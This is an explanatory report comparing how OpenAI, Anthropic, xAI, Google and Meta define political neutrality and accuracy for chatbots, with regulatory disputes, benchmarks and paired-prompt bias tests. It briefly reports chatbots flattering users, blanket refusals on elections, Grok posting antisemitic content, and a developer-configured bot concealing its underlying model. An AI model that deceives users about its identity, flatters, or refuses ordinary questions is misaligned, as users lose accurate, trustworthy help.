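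OpenAI sorts questions by type, which gives its model an order of priority that the US federal principles lack. For factual questions, accuracy comes first, and the model doesn't have to give equal space to the view that the Earth is flat. The sorting also deals with a case that Trump complained about in Executive Order 14319. OpenAI says the model should answer "Yes" when asked whether it would be okay to misgender one person to stop a nuclear war, and rejects both "No" and a reply about how complex the question is.

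But the sorting requires judgment, and some of OpenAI's choices are debatable. If a user asks whether it is OK to celebrate Independence Day, OpenAI wants the model to answer "Absolutely!" and counts a reply that dwells on the nation's history and marginalised communities as a violation. That is probably the right answer for someone who wants reassurance about celebrating, but a user who thinks the holiday is morally questionable could reasonably object that the model has taken a side.

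Mixed questions are harder because the sorting puts each question in one category. OpenAI's sample answer on whether to raise taxes on the wealthy gives each side a paragraph and ends by saying that the decision depends on revenue goals, economic impact and values. It contains no estimate of how much revenue a tax would raise or how much investment it would deter. It also states without attribution that higher taxes "can generate significant revenue", but attributes the worry about investment to opponents. A model that copied this pattern on the minimum wage could present both sides fairly without mentioning that about one in a hundred low-paid jobs would disappear.

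OpenAI's guidance is also ambiguous about how much space each view should get. OpenAI tells the model to divide its attention in proportion to the views' "level of acceptance and evidential support". A widely accepted view can have little evidence behind it. Suppose half the public believes that a $15 minimum wage would destroy a third of low-paid jobs. That estimate would get half of the answer if the model went by acceptance, but a sentence at most if it went by evidence. The rule for factual questions suggests that evidence should take priority, though the sentence about proportions doesn't make this clear.

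OpenAI's October 2025 research on political bias has a similar problem. The article *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users' political views* points out that the company never defined "bias". OpenAI measured whether a model voices political opinions of its own, amplifies a user's emotional language or presents only one side of a contested topic. None of these measures whether the answer is correct.

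### Impartiality under separate rules

OpenAI mostly states its demands for impartiality in other parts of the document, under other names. One rule, "Uphold fairness", requires the model to apply the same standards across similar situations. In the document's example, if a proof of the Pythagorean theorem earns 5 out of 5 when the student is named Mike, the same proof must earn 5 when the student is named Maria. Users and outside developers cannot override this rule.

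OpenAI asks its models to be equally willing to help with different political opinions. The model should generally argue for any point on the spectrum of opinion, including a case for limiting buildings to three storeys or a critique of OpenAI itself. It should also write an argument that Stalin was a good leader, although the sample reply begins by mentioning the millions of deaths under his regime. The argument for low buildings has no such preface. Few people would call that difference unfair, but it shows that deciding what counts as "like requests" takes judgement.

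The company also counts refusing to discuss a polarising subject as a form of agenda, because refusal "implicitly endorses the status quo narrative". Fisher and colleagues view refusal more favourably, as one way to approximate neutrality. The company has another rule against messages designed to manipulate the political views of particular people or demographic groups, whatever the topic or party.

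The rule against sycophancy, meaning flattery and reflexive agreement, helps with the chatbot that gave the union organiser and the restaurant owner whichever job figure suited each of them. Gert's definition left open in what respect the chatbot must treat the two equally. OpenAI names one: the factual aspects of an answer to an objective question should not depend on how the user phrases it. OpenAI also lists "selective emphasis" among the ways a model might improperly steer people. Under these rules, the chatbot should give the organiser and the owner the same account.

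### Who can switch objectivity off

OpenAI ranks instructions by authority. "Root" rules are fixed, and only OpenAI can change "system" rules. Instructions from developers, the businesses that build products on OpenAI's models, rank next, followed by instructions from users. A developer or user can override a "user"-level default with an explicit instruction. Context alone can override a "guideline", the weakest kind of rule.

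Objectivity is a user-level default in OpenAI's Model Spec, which means developers and users can override it. In one example, a developer instructs the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action. When a user asks whether it believes in affirmative action, the model should say no and argue against it. OpenAI acknowledges that the user may not know about the instruction. A federal contractor who hid such an instruction might therefore comply with the Model Spec but still fall outside the user exception in Executive Order 14319.

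Truthfulness is also a user-level default, so a developer can switch it off. In another example, a company doesn't want customers to know that its bot, Fred, is built on OpenAI's GPT-4. If a customer asks directly, the model should reply that it isn't sure and is "just a bot named Fred". OpenAI adds that developers who mislead people may violate its usage policies, so it lets the model comply and relies on policing its customers.

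It makes stricter promises for ChatGPT itself. Customisation there must not override any principle above guideline level, and third parties must not introduce biases or omissions that undermine users' ability to form informed opinions. An exception allows the product to be adapted to local law, which could matter in a country that prescribes an official view of its history. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) repeats that the company will never use system messages in its own products "to intentionally compromise objectivity". Like the ban in the executive order, this pledge depends on intent. It also covers only system messages, so a slant from post-training could violate the default without violating the pledge.

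OpenAI gives two main reasons for the default, autonomy and trust. It argues that forming opinions is part of a person's identity, and that an assistant is meant to "assist humanity, not to shape it". In the March document, it also calls truthfulness and objectivity "anchors for trust and predictability", which is why only an explicit instruction can override them. OpenAI accepts that deciding what "helpful and safe" means is "inherently value-laden", and gives this as a reason to publish its rules so that people can argue about them.

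### The revision of October 2026

On 29 October 2026 OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that more capable models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't address. The company dropped most of its detailed guidance on style, but Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists approaching questions objectively among the stronger defaults that remain.

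In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) found the old and new texts similar in philosophy and in practice. The ranking of instructions is fundamentally the same, and users can still explicitly override user-level rules. OpenAI did not change its "red-line principles", which include the commitments about ChatGPT.

OpenAI now treats faithfulness to intent as the foundation and wants the model to work out what people want from context, including past conversations and memories. On its own, this would make objectivity harder to maintain. A model that remembers the union organiser's earlier chats could easily infer that she would enjoy a one-sided case for $15. Under OpenAI's rule, as Newsroom America reports, the model should not assume that users or developers want a particular perspective because of what it thinks they would like to hear, though they can ask for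 one. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) describes the rule in the same way. The organiser's earlier chats may therefore affect the length or tone of her answer, but the model should argue one side only if she asks.

These are all OpenAI's aims. In tests covering the whole Model Spec, not just objectivity, OpenAI found that GPT-4o complied 72% of the time and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking 87%.

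### Anthropic puts honesty above balance

Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. Mowshowitz contrasts the document's emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's reliance on rules. The two companies ask for similar behaviour on politics. By default, Claude should give balanced information, prefer neutral terms to loaded ones, make the best case for most viewpoints when asked, and not share its own political opinions unless there is good reason to. Anthropic compares this reticence to that of professionals who deal with the public.

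Claude is supposed to present several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus. Elsewhere, Anthropic wants it to prioritise accuracy and follow the evidence, even when an official scientific or government body disagrees. This goes further than OpenAI's advice to use reliable sources, and requires more judgement from the model.

Anthropic lets business customers turn off balance but mostly not honesty. An operator, Anthropic's term for a company that builds on Claude, can turn off balance to run an app for debate practice, for example, but can't have Claude deceive users in ways that damage their interests. A persuasive essay doesn't count as a lie, because both sides understand that Claude is not giving its own view. An operator may also give Claude another name and ask it not to confirm which model it is, but Claude should not directly deny being Claude.

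Anthropic says Claude talks to so many people that nudging them toward its own views could affect society far more than one person doing the same, so the company wants Claude to protect users' ability to reason for themselves.

In an earlier document, *Measuring Political Bias in Claude* (November 2025), Anthropic said it wanted people across the political spectrum to see Claude as fair. One trait it used in training was to answer so that nobody could identify Claude as either conservative or liberal. This standard concerns slant, and it can conflict with accuracy. If one party denies that a higher minimum wage costs any jobs, a correct estimate of the losses will sound to some readers like the other party's position. Anthropic also asked for factual accuracy in the document, but did not say there which aim should take priority.

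### xAI and truth-seeking

Elon Musk's company xAI promises accuracy above all. Musk has said since 2023 that he wants a "maximum truth-seeking AI". He wants this partly for safety, because he thinks training an AI to say false things for political reasons is dangerous, and that an AI trying to understand the universe would find humans too interesting to destroy.

xAI began publishing the system prompts for its chatbot Grok in May 2025, after Grok kept bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations, which xAI blamed on an unauthorised change to the prompt. In July 2025 the prompt instructed Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. xAI removed that line within days, after Grok posted antisemitic messages and praised Hitler.

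Grok's system prompt required claims to be substantiated, which is a standard of accuracy. But it also told Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased, so Grok would discount them in advance, whereas a detached reasoner would check them for bias first. For controversial questions, xAI told Grok to search for sources representing all parties, which is a kind of balance in the research but not necessarily in the answer. When users noticed Grok 4 looking up Musk's posts before answering contested questions, xAI added an instruction that answers must come from independent analysis, not from the stated beliefs of Musk or the company. Businesses that build on Grok can write their own system prompts.

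### Google and Meta

Google's promise depends on whether experts agree. In a 2023 overview of Bard, the chatbot now called Gemini, Google's James Manyika said that it should offer several perspectives on subjective topics such as politics, which neither primary sources nor expert consensus can settle. Where experts agree, the chatbot can follow them. In the mid-1980s, such a chatbot would presumably have sided with the experts Noll was reading and against the Romanian exile.

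In early 2024, Google began restricting what Gemini would answer about elections and directing people to its search engine, calling this a precaution. Refusing every party's supporters alike is impartial, but OpenAI regards such refusals as pursuing an agenda.

Meta made its main statement on neutrality when it released its Llama 4 models in April 2025. It wanted Llama to articulate both sides of a contentious issue without favouring either, and to refuse political requests less often and more evenly. Meta presented this as a correction, writing that leading models had historically leaned left because of the text available on the internet. The announcement includes no rule for contentious issues on which the evidence favours one side. Meta also let people download and retrain Llama 4, so users could undo whatever balance the company had achieved.

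| Company and date | Main sense | Questions covered | If the evidence favours one side | Who can switch it off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, October 2025, largely kept in October 2026 | Accuracy on facts; balance on moral questions | All, sorted by type | Emphasise the best-supported position | Developers and users, by explicit instruction |
| Anthropic, January 2026 | Balance and reticence, under a stricter duty of honesty | Political and other contested questions | Follow the evidence, even against official bodies | Operators can switch off balance but not most of the duty of honesty |
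| xAI, July 2025 | Accuracy, with sources from all parties | All; extra rules for controversial questions | Make the claim if it is well substantiated | Businesses that write their own system prompts |
| Google, 2023–2024 | Balance; refusal on elections | Subjective topics | Follow primary sources or expert consensus | Users can ask for one perspective, but not lift the election limits |
| Meta, April 2025 | Balance and even-handed refusals | Debated political and social topics | No stated rule | Anyone who downloads and retrains the model |

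## The view that a neutral system is an accurate one

Musk's call for a "maximum truth-seeking AI" and the FTC's complaint about suppressed accuracy both assume that a system is neutral without further adjustment if it reports what the evidence supports, no matter whom that embarrasses. On this view, bias occurs when someone distorts an answer to serve a cause. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson called this "the subversion of AI systems for ideological ends" in the agency's announcement of its proposal.

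The minimum-wage example shows the appeal of this view. The best evidence there indicates a loss of one low-paid job in a hundred. Suppose that opponents of the rise claim a third and supporters claim none. A developer who is afraid of seeming partisan might have the chatbot give the midpoint, about one job in six, which is nearly seventeen times the best estimate. Using the midpoint also rewards exaggeration, because either camp can shift it in its favour by making a more extreme claim, which wouldn't change an estimate that depends only on the evidence.

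The rule also applies whatever cause the steering serves. The law firm Covington lists the FTC's examples of steering in Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026). They include changes a company makes to advance an ideology, satisfy political or public pressure, or avoid liability under a state law. The rule would therefore cover a company that slanted its answers to please the White House as well as one that slanted them to please its own staff.

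Accuracy covers part of what people mean by fairness between groups. Developers trained early facial recognition systems mostly on white male faces, and the systems worked well on white men and badly on everyone else. Correcting this made them more accurate overall. ZwillGen uses this example to oppose the FTC's proposal, because the FTC suspects that such corrections distort outputs. The example also supports the accuracy view, since someone who cares only about right answers has a reason to fix a system that keeps making mistakes about one group.

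### Truthfulness as a standard for AI

Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021) give a philosophical defence of this kind of standard in *Truthful AI*. They worry that one system could tell millions of people lies tailored to each of them, while telling the truth to the experts who would notice. They want a standard that outsiders can check, so they distinguish a truthful system, which asserts only what is true, from an honest one, which asserts only what it believes.

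They prefer truthfulness to honesty because it is hard to establish what a model believes, or whether it believes anything. They also see a loophole in honesty. If training rewards a model both for honesty and for saying something convenient but false, the model may come to believe the falsehood.

No system can be right every time, so the 2021 paper "Truthful AI" proposes that AI systems avoid "negligent falsehoods". Evaluators would first judge whether a statement is unacceptably likely to be false, given how confidently the system made it. They would then ask whether AI systems at the time could have detected this, for example by checking what comparable systems output in the same situation.

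The FTC, by contrast, would mostly excuse a chatbot that made up "a third" as the share of jobs lost, but would pursue a company that secretly trained one to say "none". Evans and colleagues would judge "a third" far worse, because it is much further from the truth and a competent system would have avoided it. An inspector could apply their standard without the company's internal memos. But the standard would give little weight to the hidden agenda behind "none", which angers many people who complain about biased AI.

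The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, explains why accuracy matters more as people come to rely on chatbots in its comment supporting the FTC's proposal, *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026). It cites Pew surveys in which about half of American adults use chatbots, up from a third in 2024. Pew also found that people click on the sources cited in an AI search summary only 1% of the time. Because readers rarely check the sources, the summary itself needs to be accurate.

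FDD also notes that governments such as Russia's and China's publish large amounts of free material, partly to influence what language models learn and look up. Its research found that state-aligned media were overrepresented in American models' answers about international conflicts, so a system could follow the evidence it finds and end up repeating one government's case. FDD wants companies to label such sources without ruling on whether their claims are true. A defender of the accuracy view can welcome the labels, since following the evidence includes weighing sources, but weighing them takes more judgement than simply repeating what most of them say.

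### How researchers score accuracy

Researchers test accuracy by comparing a model's replies with a ground truth, an answer they treat as settled, and they choose questions that make this easy. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) describes one such set of questions, FACTS Parametric, which tests what a model retains from training. Its designers collected questions of interest to many users and kept those that were hard for models. They required each question to have a single correct answer that Wikipedia explicitly supports.

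Even for short factual questions, the answer key can be wrong. OpenAI published a set of such questions, called SimpleQA, in 2024, and Google DeepMind lists incorrect labels among the set's faults. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025) describes a corrected set of 1,000 questions produced by Google researchers. Where sources contradicted each other, the researchers had to reconcile them before they could decide on the right answer.

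Researchers also have to decide how to treat a model that declines to answer. Suppose two models are each asked 100 questions. The first gets 60 right and 20 wrong, and declines to answer the other 20. The second answers every question and gets 64 right and 36 wrong.

| Method of scoring | Cautious model | Bold model |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all questions right | 60 | 64 |
| Harmonic mean of that share and the share right among questions attempted | 67 | 64 |
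| Right answers minus wrong answers | 40 | 28 |

The bold model wins by the first method and loses by the other two, and all three are in use. According to Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified* page, Google scores this test with the harmonic mean, while Epoch prefers the simple share because it is easier to interpret. In August 2026 Epoch began instructing models not to abstain and retired the scores measured without that instruction.

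The third method, from *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), is meant to reward models for recognising the limits of their knowledge. Under its index, a model gains on average by answering whenever it is more likely to be right than wrong. If the index deducted three points for each error, a model would gain only when it was more than 75% sure. The right penalty depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer, which is the question Rudner raised about approving drugs, so even a test of pure accuracy contains a value judgement, though not usually a partisan one.

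Models have improved quickly on all of these measures. In December 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) reported that Gemini 3 Pro scored 72.1% on SimpleQA Verified, compared with 54.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini 3 Pro also led on the full FACTS suite, which includes tests with web search and images, but it scored only 68.8%. When the testing company Artificial Analysis (2025) launched AA-Omniscience in November 2025, leading models scored only slightly above 0 on its scale of −100 to 100. By late 2026, the leaderboard on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* page had Gemini 4 Carbon at 54, Claude Opus 5.5 at 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 at 46.

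Fable 5.1 nevertheless had the highest share of right answers, 68%. The gap between its two scores implies that it got about 22% of the questions wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon's share of right answers was no higher, so it got at most about 14% wrong and must owe its lead to declining more often. The designers made the questions difficult, so neither figure measures how often a chatbot is wrong about everyday matters.

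Companies advertise such numbers, which matters legally. Sayyed (2026), in a partly supportive comment on the FTC's proposal, agrees that AI products are not exempt from the law on deception, and cites past cases against companies that misrepresented what their AI could do. Even a claim as specific as a published error rate can change. On the day OpenAI launched its Astra model, its blog post first gave a hallucination rate of 4.2% and, about three hours later, 2%, according to Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026). OpenAI also lowered the previous model's figure from 12.2% to 9.4%. It said it had made fixes so that the numbers reflected its best estimate.

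### Calibration

To test whether a system expresses the right amount of confidence, Evans and colleagues suggest measuring its calibration. A system is calibrated if the claims it makes with 80% confidence are true about 80% of the time, and likewise at every other level. Suppose that testers put 500 questions to a chatbot and ask it to state its confidence in each answer. (The figures are again fictitious.)

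| Stated confidence | Number of answers | Right answers if calibrated | Right answers in fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 200 | 120 | 118 |
| 80% | 200 | 160 | 130 |
| 95% | 100 | 95 | 94 |

The chatbot does well at 60% and 95%. At 80% it is overconfident, because only 65% of those answers are right. A common summary is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the number of answers at each level. Here the gaps are 1, 15 and 1 percentage points, so the average is 0.4 × 1 + 0.4 × 15 + 0.2 × 1 = 6.6 points.

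A system can be calibrated without being informative. If half the answers in a long list of yes-or-no questions are "yes", a chatbot that says "fifty-fifty" every time is perfectly calibrated, but its answers are useless.

Good calibration overall can also hide a political lean. Suppose a chatbot makes 100 claims with 80% confidence, 50 that the left likes and 50 that the right likes. If 45 of the first group and 35 of the second are true, the chatbot looks perfectly calibrated, because 80 of the 100 claims are true. But it was underconfident about the claims the left likes, 90% of which are true, and overconfident about the claims the right likes, 70% of which are true. Testers could detect this by calculating calibration separately for each group. That they could find a partisan slant using only the standard of accuracy counts in favour of the view that accuracy is the neutrality we need.

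The method works only when testers have many claims and know which ones turned out to be true. If a chatbot gives an 80% chance that a $15 minimum wage will eliminate fewer than two jobs in a hundred, we can't judge from the outcome in one state whether 80% was right.

### Who decides which questions have a correct answer?

Testers can score accuracy only on questions that have a correct answer, and somebody has to decide which questions those are. In *Consumers deserve the truth about AI systems*, Cobun Zweifel-Keegan asks where the FTC's standard for accuracy should come from. "Accurate" could mean that a model faithfully reflects its training data, however skewed, or that the training data reflect reality. ZwillGen asked three chatbots to name the three most influential Americans of the 20th century. All three named Franklin Roosevelt and Martin Luther King, but ChatGPT added Einstein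 where Claude and Gemini added Henry Ford. Neither list is wrong, and a tester could not score one as more accurate than the other.

Mind-independence is a poor criterion for choosing test questions, even though it is what people usually mean when they call a question factual. Nobody can check for it directly, and it admits questions that nobody can answer. Read strictly, it would also exclude some of the best test questions. Who won an election depends on what voters preferred, and the legal minimum wage depends on what legislators decided, yet a tester can look up both answers.

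A second candidate is agreement among informed people who have investigated the matter independently. Evans and colleagues use something like this when they call a question settled if it is uncontroversial among the vast majority of those who investigate it thoroughly. This criterion excludes some questions of fact. One of their own examples of reasonable disagreement is the effect of minimum wage laws on unemployment, which surely has an answer even if economists haven't agreed on it. The criterion also admits some moral verdicts, because nearly everyone who has studied slavery thinks it was wrong. Perhaps that is a moral fact, as many philosophers believe, but widespread agreement doesn't prove it. Someone also has to decide who counts as informed, and as Noll observed about abortion, each camp will choose its own people. Independence is hard to establish too, since a thousand investigators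 who all relied on the same state-funded websites would provide no more independent evidence than one.

Expert consensus is easier to look up, and for most scientific questions it is the best guide available. But it can be wrong, and experts can agree on questions outside their expertise. If nine in ten economists supported a $15 minimum wage, a chatbot could accurately report that figure, but it couldn't present "the state should go ahead" as an established fact, because the economists' support would depend partly on how they weigh higher pay against lost jobs.

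Official records at least give a tester something to cite, and they work well for the date of a law or the text of a speech. But a record establishes only what an office wrote down, which may depend on the office's definitions or interests, and the office may later revise it. OpenAI, for example, changed its first published figure for Astra by the same evening, so a tester using the first figure as an answer key would have marked the later one as an error.

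Evans and colleagues suggest a partial solution, which is to penalise only overconfidence when evaluators can't settle a question. A chatbot would fail if it flatly denied that a high minimum wage reduces employment, but would pass if it said that a high minimum wage didn't seem to reduce employment much in most places and added that many people disagree. They would even let a system say that the Earth seems flat to it, provided it added that almost every scientist disagrees. OpenAI wouldn't accept that answer from its models, but Evans and colleagues want to leave room for challenges to a mistaken consensus.

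This reduces the damage from a bad ruling, but evaluators still have to decide which questions are settled. Evans and colleagues worry that politicians could appoint sympathetic judges, whose rulings would then persist as precedents. They suggest several evaluating bodies or a decentralised one, with judgements based on evidence instead of past rulings. They regard a rule that forbids AI systems to express a particular opinion, even with caveats, as a warning sign.

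### Missouri and the ranking of presidents

Andrew Bailey, then Missouri's attorney general, soon declared a contested question settled. On 23 June 2025 MRC Free Speech America, a conservative campaign group, asked six chatbots to rank the last five US presidents "specifically in regards to antisemitism". MRC Free Speech America (2025) reported that Gemini, ChatGPT and Meta AI placed Trump last, while Grok and DeepSeek placed him first. Microsoft's Copilot refused to answer.

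Bailey's office sent demand letters to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta. A press release from the Missouri Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bailey Fights To Expose Big Tech Censorship Of President Trump*, called the ranking a "straightforward historical question". In his letter to Microsoft, dated 9 July, Bailey (2025) went further, writing that the chatbot's results appeared to disregard "objective historical facts" and suggesting that Microsoft might be misrepresenting its product under Missouri's consumer protection law. The FTC's proposal a year later used similar reasoning, that a company deceives its customers when it promises facts and delivers a narrative.

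Bailey cited the facts that Trump moved the American embassy in Israel to Jerusalem, signed the Abraham Accords between Israel and several Arab states, has Jewish family members and has consistently supported Israel. The chatbots that ranked Trump last mostly cited other things. MRC's article mentions his remark about "very fine people on both sides" after the 2017 rally in Charlottesville, where white supremacists marched. JTA's *Missouri’s top lawyer threatens tech companies after AI chatbots rank Trump low* adds his use of the word "shylock" and his link to the white nationalist Nick Fuentes. Someone could accept every item on both lists and still not know where to rank him.

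Some of the complaints do concern accuracy. MRC objected that chatbots quoted Trump's Charlottesville remark without adding that he had also said neo-Nazis should be "condemned totally", an omission that could mislead a reader even if the quotation is genuine. Grok did mention that he condemned them. Meta AI ranked Biden first while acknowledging that its search results contained no direct information on his stance, so the ranking was far more definite than its evidence justified. Bailey's letter to Microsoft was itself wrong to say that Copilot had rated Trump "dead last", because the MRC article he cited says Copilot refused to answer.

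None of this makes "Trump last" a factual error. Elizabeth Nolan Brown (2025), in *Missouri Harasses AI Companies Over Chatbots Dissing Glorious Leader Trump*, replied that there is no objective answer to who was the "best president" on any matter, because the answer depends on a person's values. This is slightly too strong, since the chatbots could have got the order right or wrong if the user had asked for a ranking by the number of antisemitic incidents recorded in each president's term. But the user didn't specify a measure, and Bailey's case depends on there being only one.

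If Bailey's real objection was that chatbots present a contestable verdict as fact, it applied equally to Grok and DeepSeek, which ranked Trump first. He had not sent a letter to Grok's maker, xAI, when the journalist Casey Newton wrote *The campaign to make it illegal for ChatGPT to criticize Trump* for Platformer. Under the standard of Evans and colleagues, ranking Trump either first or last without hedging would be overconfident.

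Bailey also demanded impartiality in the letter, asking whether Microsoft's algorithms had a "disparate effect" on anyone because of political affiliation. An accurate system will often have such an effect, because politicians' records differ. If one president had the worst record by some agreed measure, a chatbot that reported it accurately would fail Bailey's test. The FTC objects to Colorado's law on similar grounds.

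Two law professors told Newton that the companies had a strong legal position. Genevieve Lakier of the University of Chicago said that a state can't threaten a consumer protection case to pressure companies into changing how their products rank Trump. If the FTC's proposal had existed then, quietly moving Trump up the list to satisfy Bailey could itself have counted as deception, because the FTC lists changing outputs under political pressure as a possible example.

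### Splitting the question

A defender of the accuracy view can reply that most political questions have a factual part and an evaluative part. We could require the system to be accurate about the facts and let it leave the values to the user. The minimum-wage question divides quite neatly into how many jobs are lost and whether the higher pay is worth that loss, but the ranking of presidents is harder to divide this way.

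People can agree on the record of what each president signed and said and still disagree, because their values differ, about how much each item should count. Suppose everyone agreed on scores out of ten for two fictitious presidents. President A gets 9 for policy toward Israel and 3 for responding to extremists at home, while President B gets 5 and 8. With equal weights, B wins by 6.5 to 6. If policy toward Israel counts double, A wins by 7 to 6, even though no fact has changed. A chatbot could explain this and ask which weights the user prefers, which would be a better answer than any of the five rankings MRC received.

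But the two parts aren't completely separate. Before anyone can choose weights, someone has to decide what goes on the list, including whether support for Israel counts as opposition to antisemitism. The chatbots' answers differed even on whether similar actions counted for or against Trump. DeepSeek's answer praised him for extending civil rights protections to Jewish students on campus, while Meta AI's marked him down for threatening Harvard's tax-exempt status over allegations of antisemitism.

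The factual part also involves choices. MRC's evidence against Biden includes the Anti-Defamation League's count of antisemitic incidents, which rose from 2,026 in 2020 to 9,354 in 2024. The count depends on what the League decided to treat as an incident. Whether Biden caused any of the increase is a separate factual question, and it is very hard to answer, particularly because the period includes the Hamas attack of October 2023 and the war in Gaza.

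Some words also describe and judge at the same time. ChatGPT wrote that Trump had "downplayed or equivocated" in response to far-right violence. A more careful system could quote him instead, but it would have to choose which sentences to quote, and the dispute over Charlottesville is largely about that choice. Evans and colleagues accept that a system which says only true things can still cherry-pick. They suggest that users ask follow-up questions, such as whether the user would change their mind after researching the subject for a day, which helps users who already suspect that something is missing.

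The split is therefore worth making, but it takes judgement that a factuality test can't check afterwards. Suppose a designer added the ranking of presidents to SimpleQA Verified with "Trump first" as the correct answer. Grok and DeepSeek would gain a mark and the three chatbots that put him last would lose one. If the key were "Trump last", the marks would be reversed. The test would produce scores either way, because it measures how often a model matches the key. Disagreement among the models wouldn't expose the mistake, since models also disagree about obscure dates, and agreement wouldn't prove that the question belonged in the test, since models can share an error. Designers have to judge whether a question has a mind-independent answer before they write the key, and officials who want a benchmark for "objectivity" will have to make that judgement about much more contentious questions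 than the ones Google chose.

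## The view that a neutral system treats opposing sides alike

The main practical attraction of treating neutrality as impartiality is that we can often test for it by comparing the replies to two requests. We don't need to know the right answer, which people dispute on the most contentious questions. If a chatbot gives the union organiser a page and the restaurant owner two sentences, we can see that it treated the owner worse without knowing how many jobs a $15 minimum wage would eliminate. Comparing replies also works for writing that tests of accuracy hardly cover, such as when a chatbot writes funny jokes about one party and feeble ones about the other.

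*Measuring political bias in Claude* (Anthropic, 2025) gives a moral argument for treating sides alike. A model that argues more persuasively for one side, or refuses to engage with some arguments, fails to respect users' independence or help them form their own judgements. A good librarian finds books for both sides of the wage debate whatever her own view, so readers who disagree with her can still rely on her. The organiser and the owner may never agree about a $15 wage, but each has a reason to want a chatbot that helps them both, since neither can be sure whom it would favour if it took sides.

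### Aim, effect and treatment

Political philosophers have long argued about what it would mean for a state to be neutral between its citizens' ideas of how to live. The distinctions they drew also apply well to companies, though a company may not have the same duties as a state.

John Rawls, in *Political Liberalism* (1993), defended **neutrality of aim**, meaning that the state does not design its institutions to favour any particular doctrine. He thought **neutrality of effect** was impracticable, because any set of laws makes some ways of life easier to sustain than others. Joseph Raz had focused on effects in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), defining neutrality as helping or hindering the parties to an equal degree. He also showed how hard this is to apply. Suppose the Reds and the Blues are at war, and our country has always sold food to the Reds but never traded with the Blues. We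 help the Reds if we keep selling and hinder them if we stop. Which choice is neutral depends on what we take as the normal state of affairs.

Will Kymlicka replied in *Liberal Individualism and Liberal Neutrality* (1989) that liberals had never promised equal results. When people are free to speak and associate, unattractive ways of life lose followers, and the state wrongs no one by letting that happen. But it must not justify its policies by ranking ways of life. Alan Patten proposed a third standard, **neutrality of treatment**, which he developed in *Equal Recognition* (2014), a book about minority languages and cultures. A state meets this standard by helping and restricting rival groups in the same ways, relative to some suitable baseline. A government that works only in the majority's language to save money may not intend to favour the majority, but it still treats the two groups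 of speakers differently.

For a chatbot, these three standards can easily conflict. A developer with no political agenda may still treat the two sides unequally if it hires raters who happen to find pro-union writing more natural, so that the organiser gets better speeches than the owner. Another developer's chatbot may write equally good speeches for both, but it will still help the organiser's campaign more if the organiser has a thousand colleagues who use it and the owner works alone. A third developer could give owners better speeches, which might even out the effect but would be unequal treatment. A fourth may train its chatbot to help everyone equally for a partisan reason, because it privately favours $15 and believes that the case for it wins whenever people hear both sides argued well.

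Impartiality, as defined here, is close to neutrality of treatment. The ban in Executive Order 14319 on "intentionally" encoded partisan judgements depends on the developer's intent, but most tests measure only outputs, so a poor score doesn't prove a breach. A perfect score doesn't rule one out either, because the developer may have encoded a judgement on a topic the test leaves out.

Aiming for equal treatment also requires deliberate political choices. One trait that Anthropic has used in training is to respect "the importance of traditional values and institutions alongside more progressive viewpoints". Including it was an intentional political judgement. The order was presumably not meant to forbid such choices, but a ban on intentional judgements needs to distinguish choices that favour a side from choices that treat the sides equally.

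### How a paired-prompt test works

A paired-prompt test sends a model the same request from two opposing political sides and compares the replies. Anthropic has released the prompts and grading instructions for its version, and its *Political Even-handedness Evaluation* explains how the test works.

The test covers 150 topics drawn from 60 broad categories of American politics, such as abortion and police reform. Each topic has two opposing positions, and each position appears in nine types of task. A prompt might ask the model to argue for a position, write a persuasive essay, say what research supports the position, or tell a funny story in its favour. This gives 150 × 9 = 1,350 pairs of prompts. The model answers each prompt once, with no follow-up.

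A grading model then compares the two replies and rates the first as better, the second as better, or the two as similarly helpful. It grades arguments on evidence and persuasiveness; stories on creativity, execution and whether they hold the reader's attention; and explanations on comprehensiveness, clarity and accuracy.

Because the grader is a language model, it gives each verdict a probability. A pair passes if "similarly helpful" gets more than half of the probability, and the model's score is the percentage of pairs that pass, so a narrow pass counts as much as a clear one. If the probabilities of "similarly helpful" for five pairs are 0.95, 0.90, 0.60, 0.55 and 0.20, the average is 0.64, but four of the five pairs pass, so the score is 80%.

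The grader also marks each reply separately for refusal and for acknowledging opposing perspectives. A reply with warnings or apologies still counts as compliant if it completes the task. The scale for opposing perspectives runs from a direct, confident argument to a reply so hedged that its position is hard to make out. This second mark measures balance more than impartiality. Anthropic treats a high rate of acknowledgment as good, although someone who asked for a persuasive essay may not.

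### What Anthropic found in November 2025

Anthropic tested two of its own models and four from competitors. Its text gives only some of the figures for Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, but they can't exceed the limits shown.

| Model | Even-handed pairs | Replies acknowledging opposing perspectives | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | At most 31% | At most 9% |
| Grok 4 | 96% | 34% | Near zero |
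| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | 46% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | 35% | 3% |
| GPT-5 | 89% | At most 31% | At most 9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | 31% | 9% |

Anthropic regards the top four as roughly equal. Llama 4's 66% is the striking figure, given Meta's stated aim of even-handedness.

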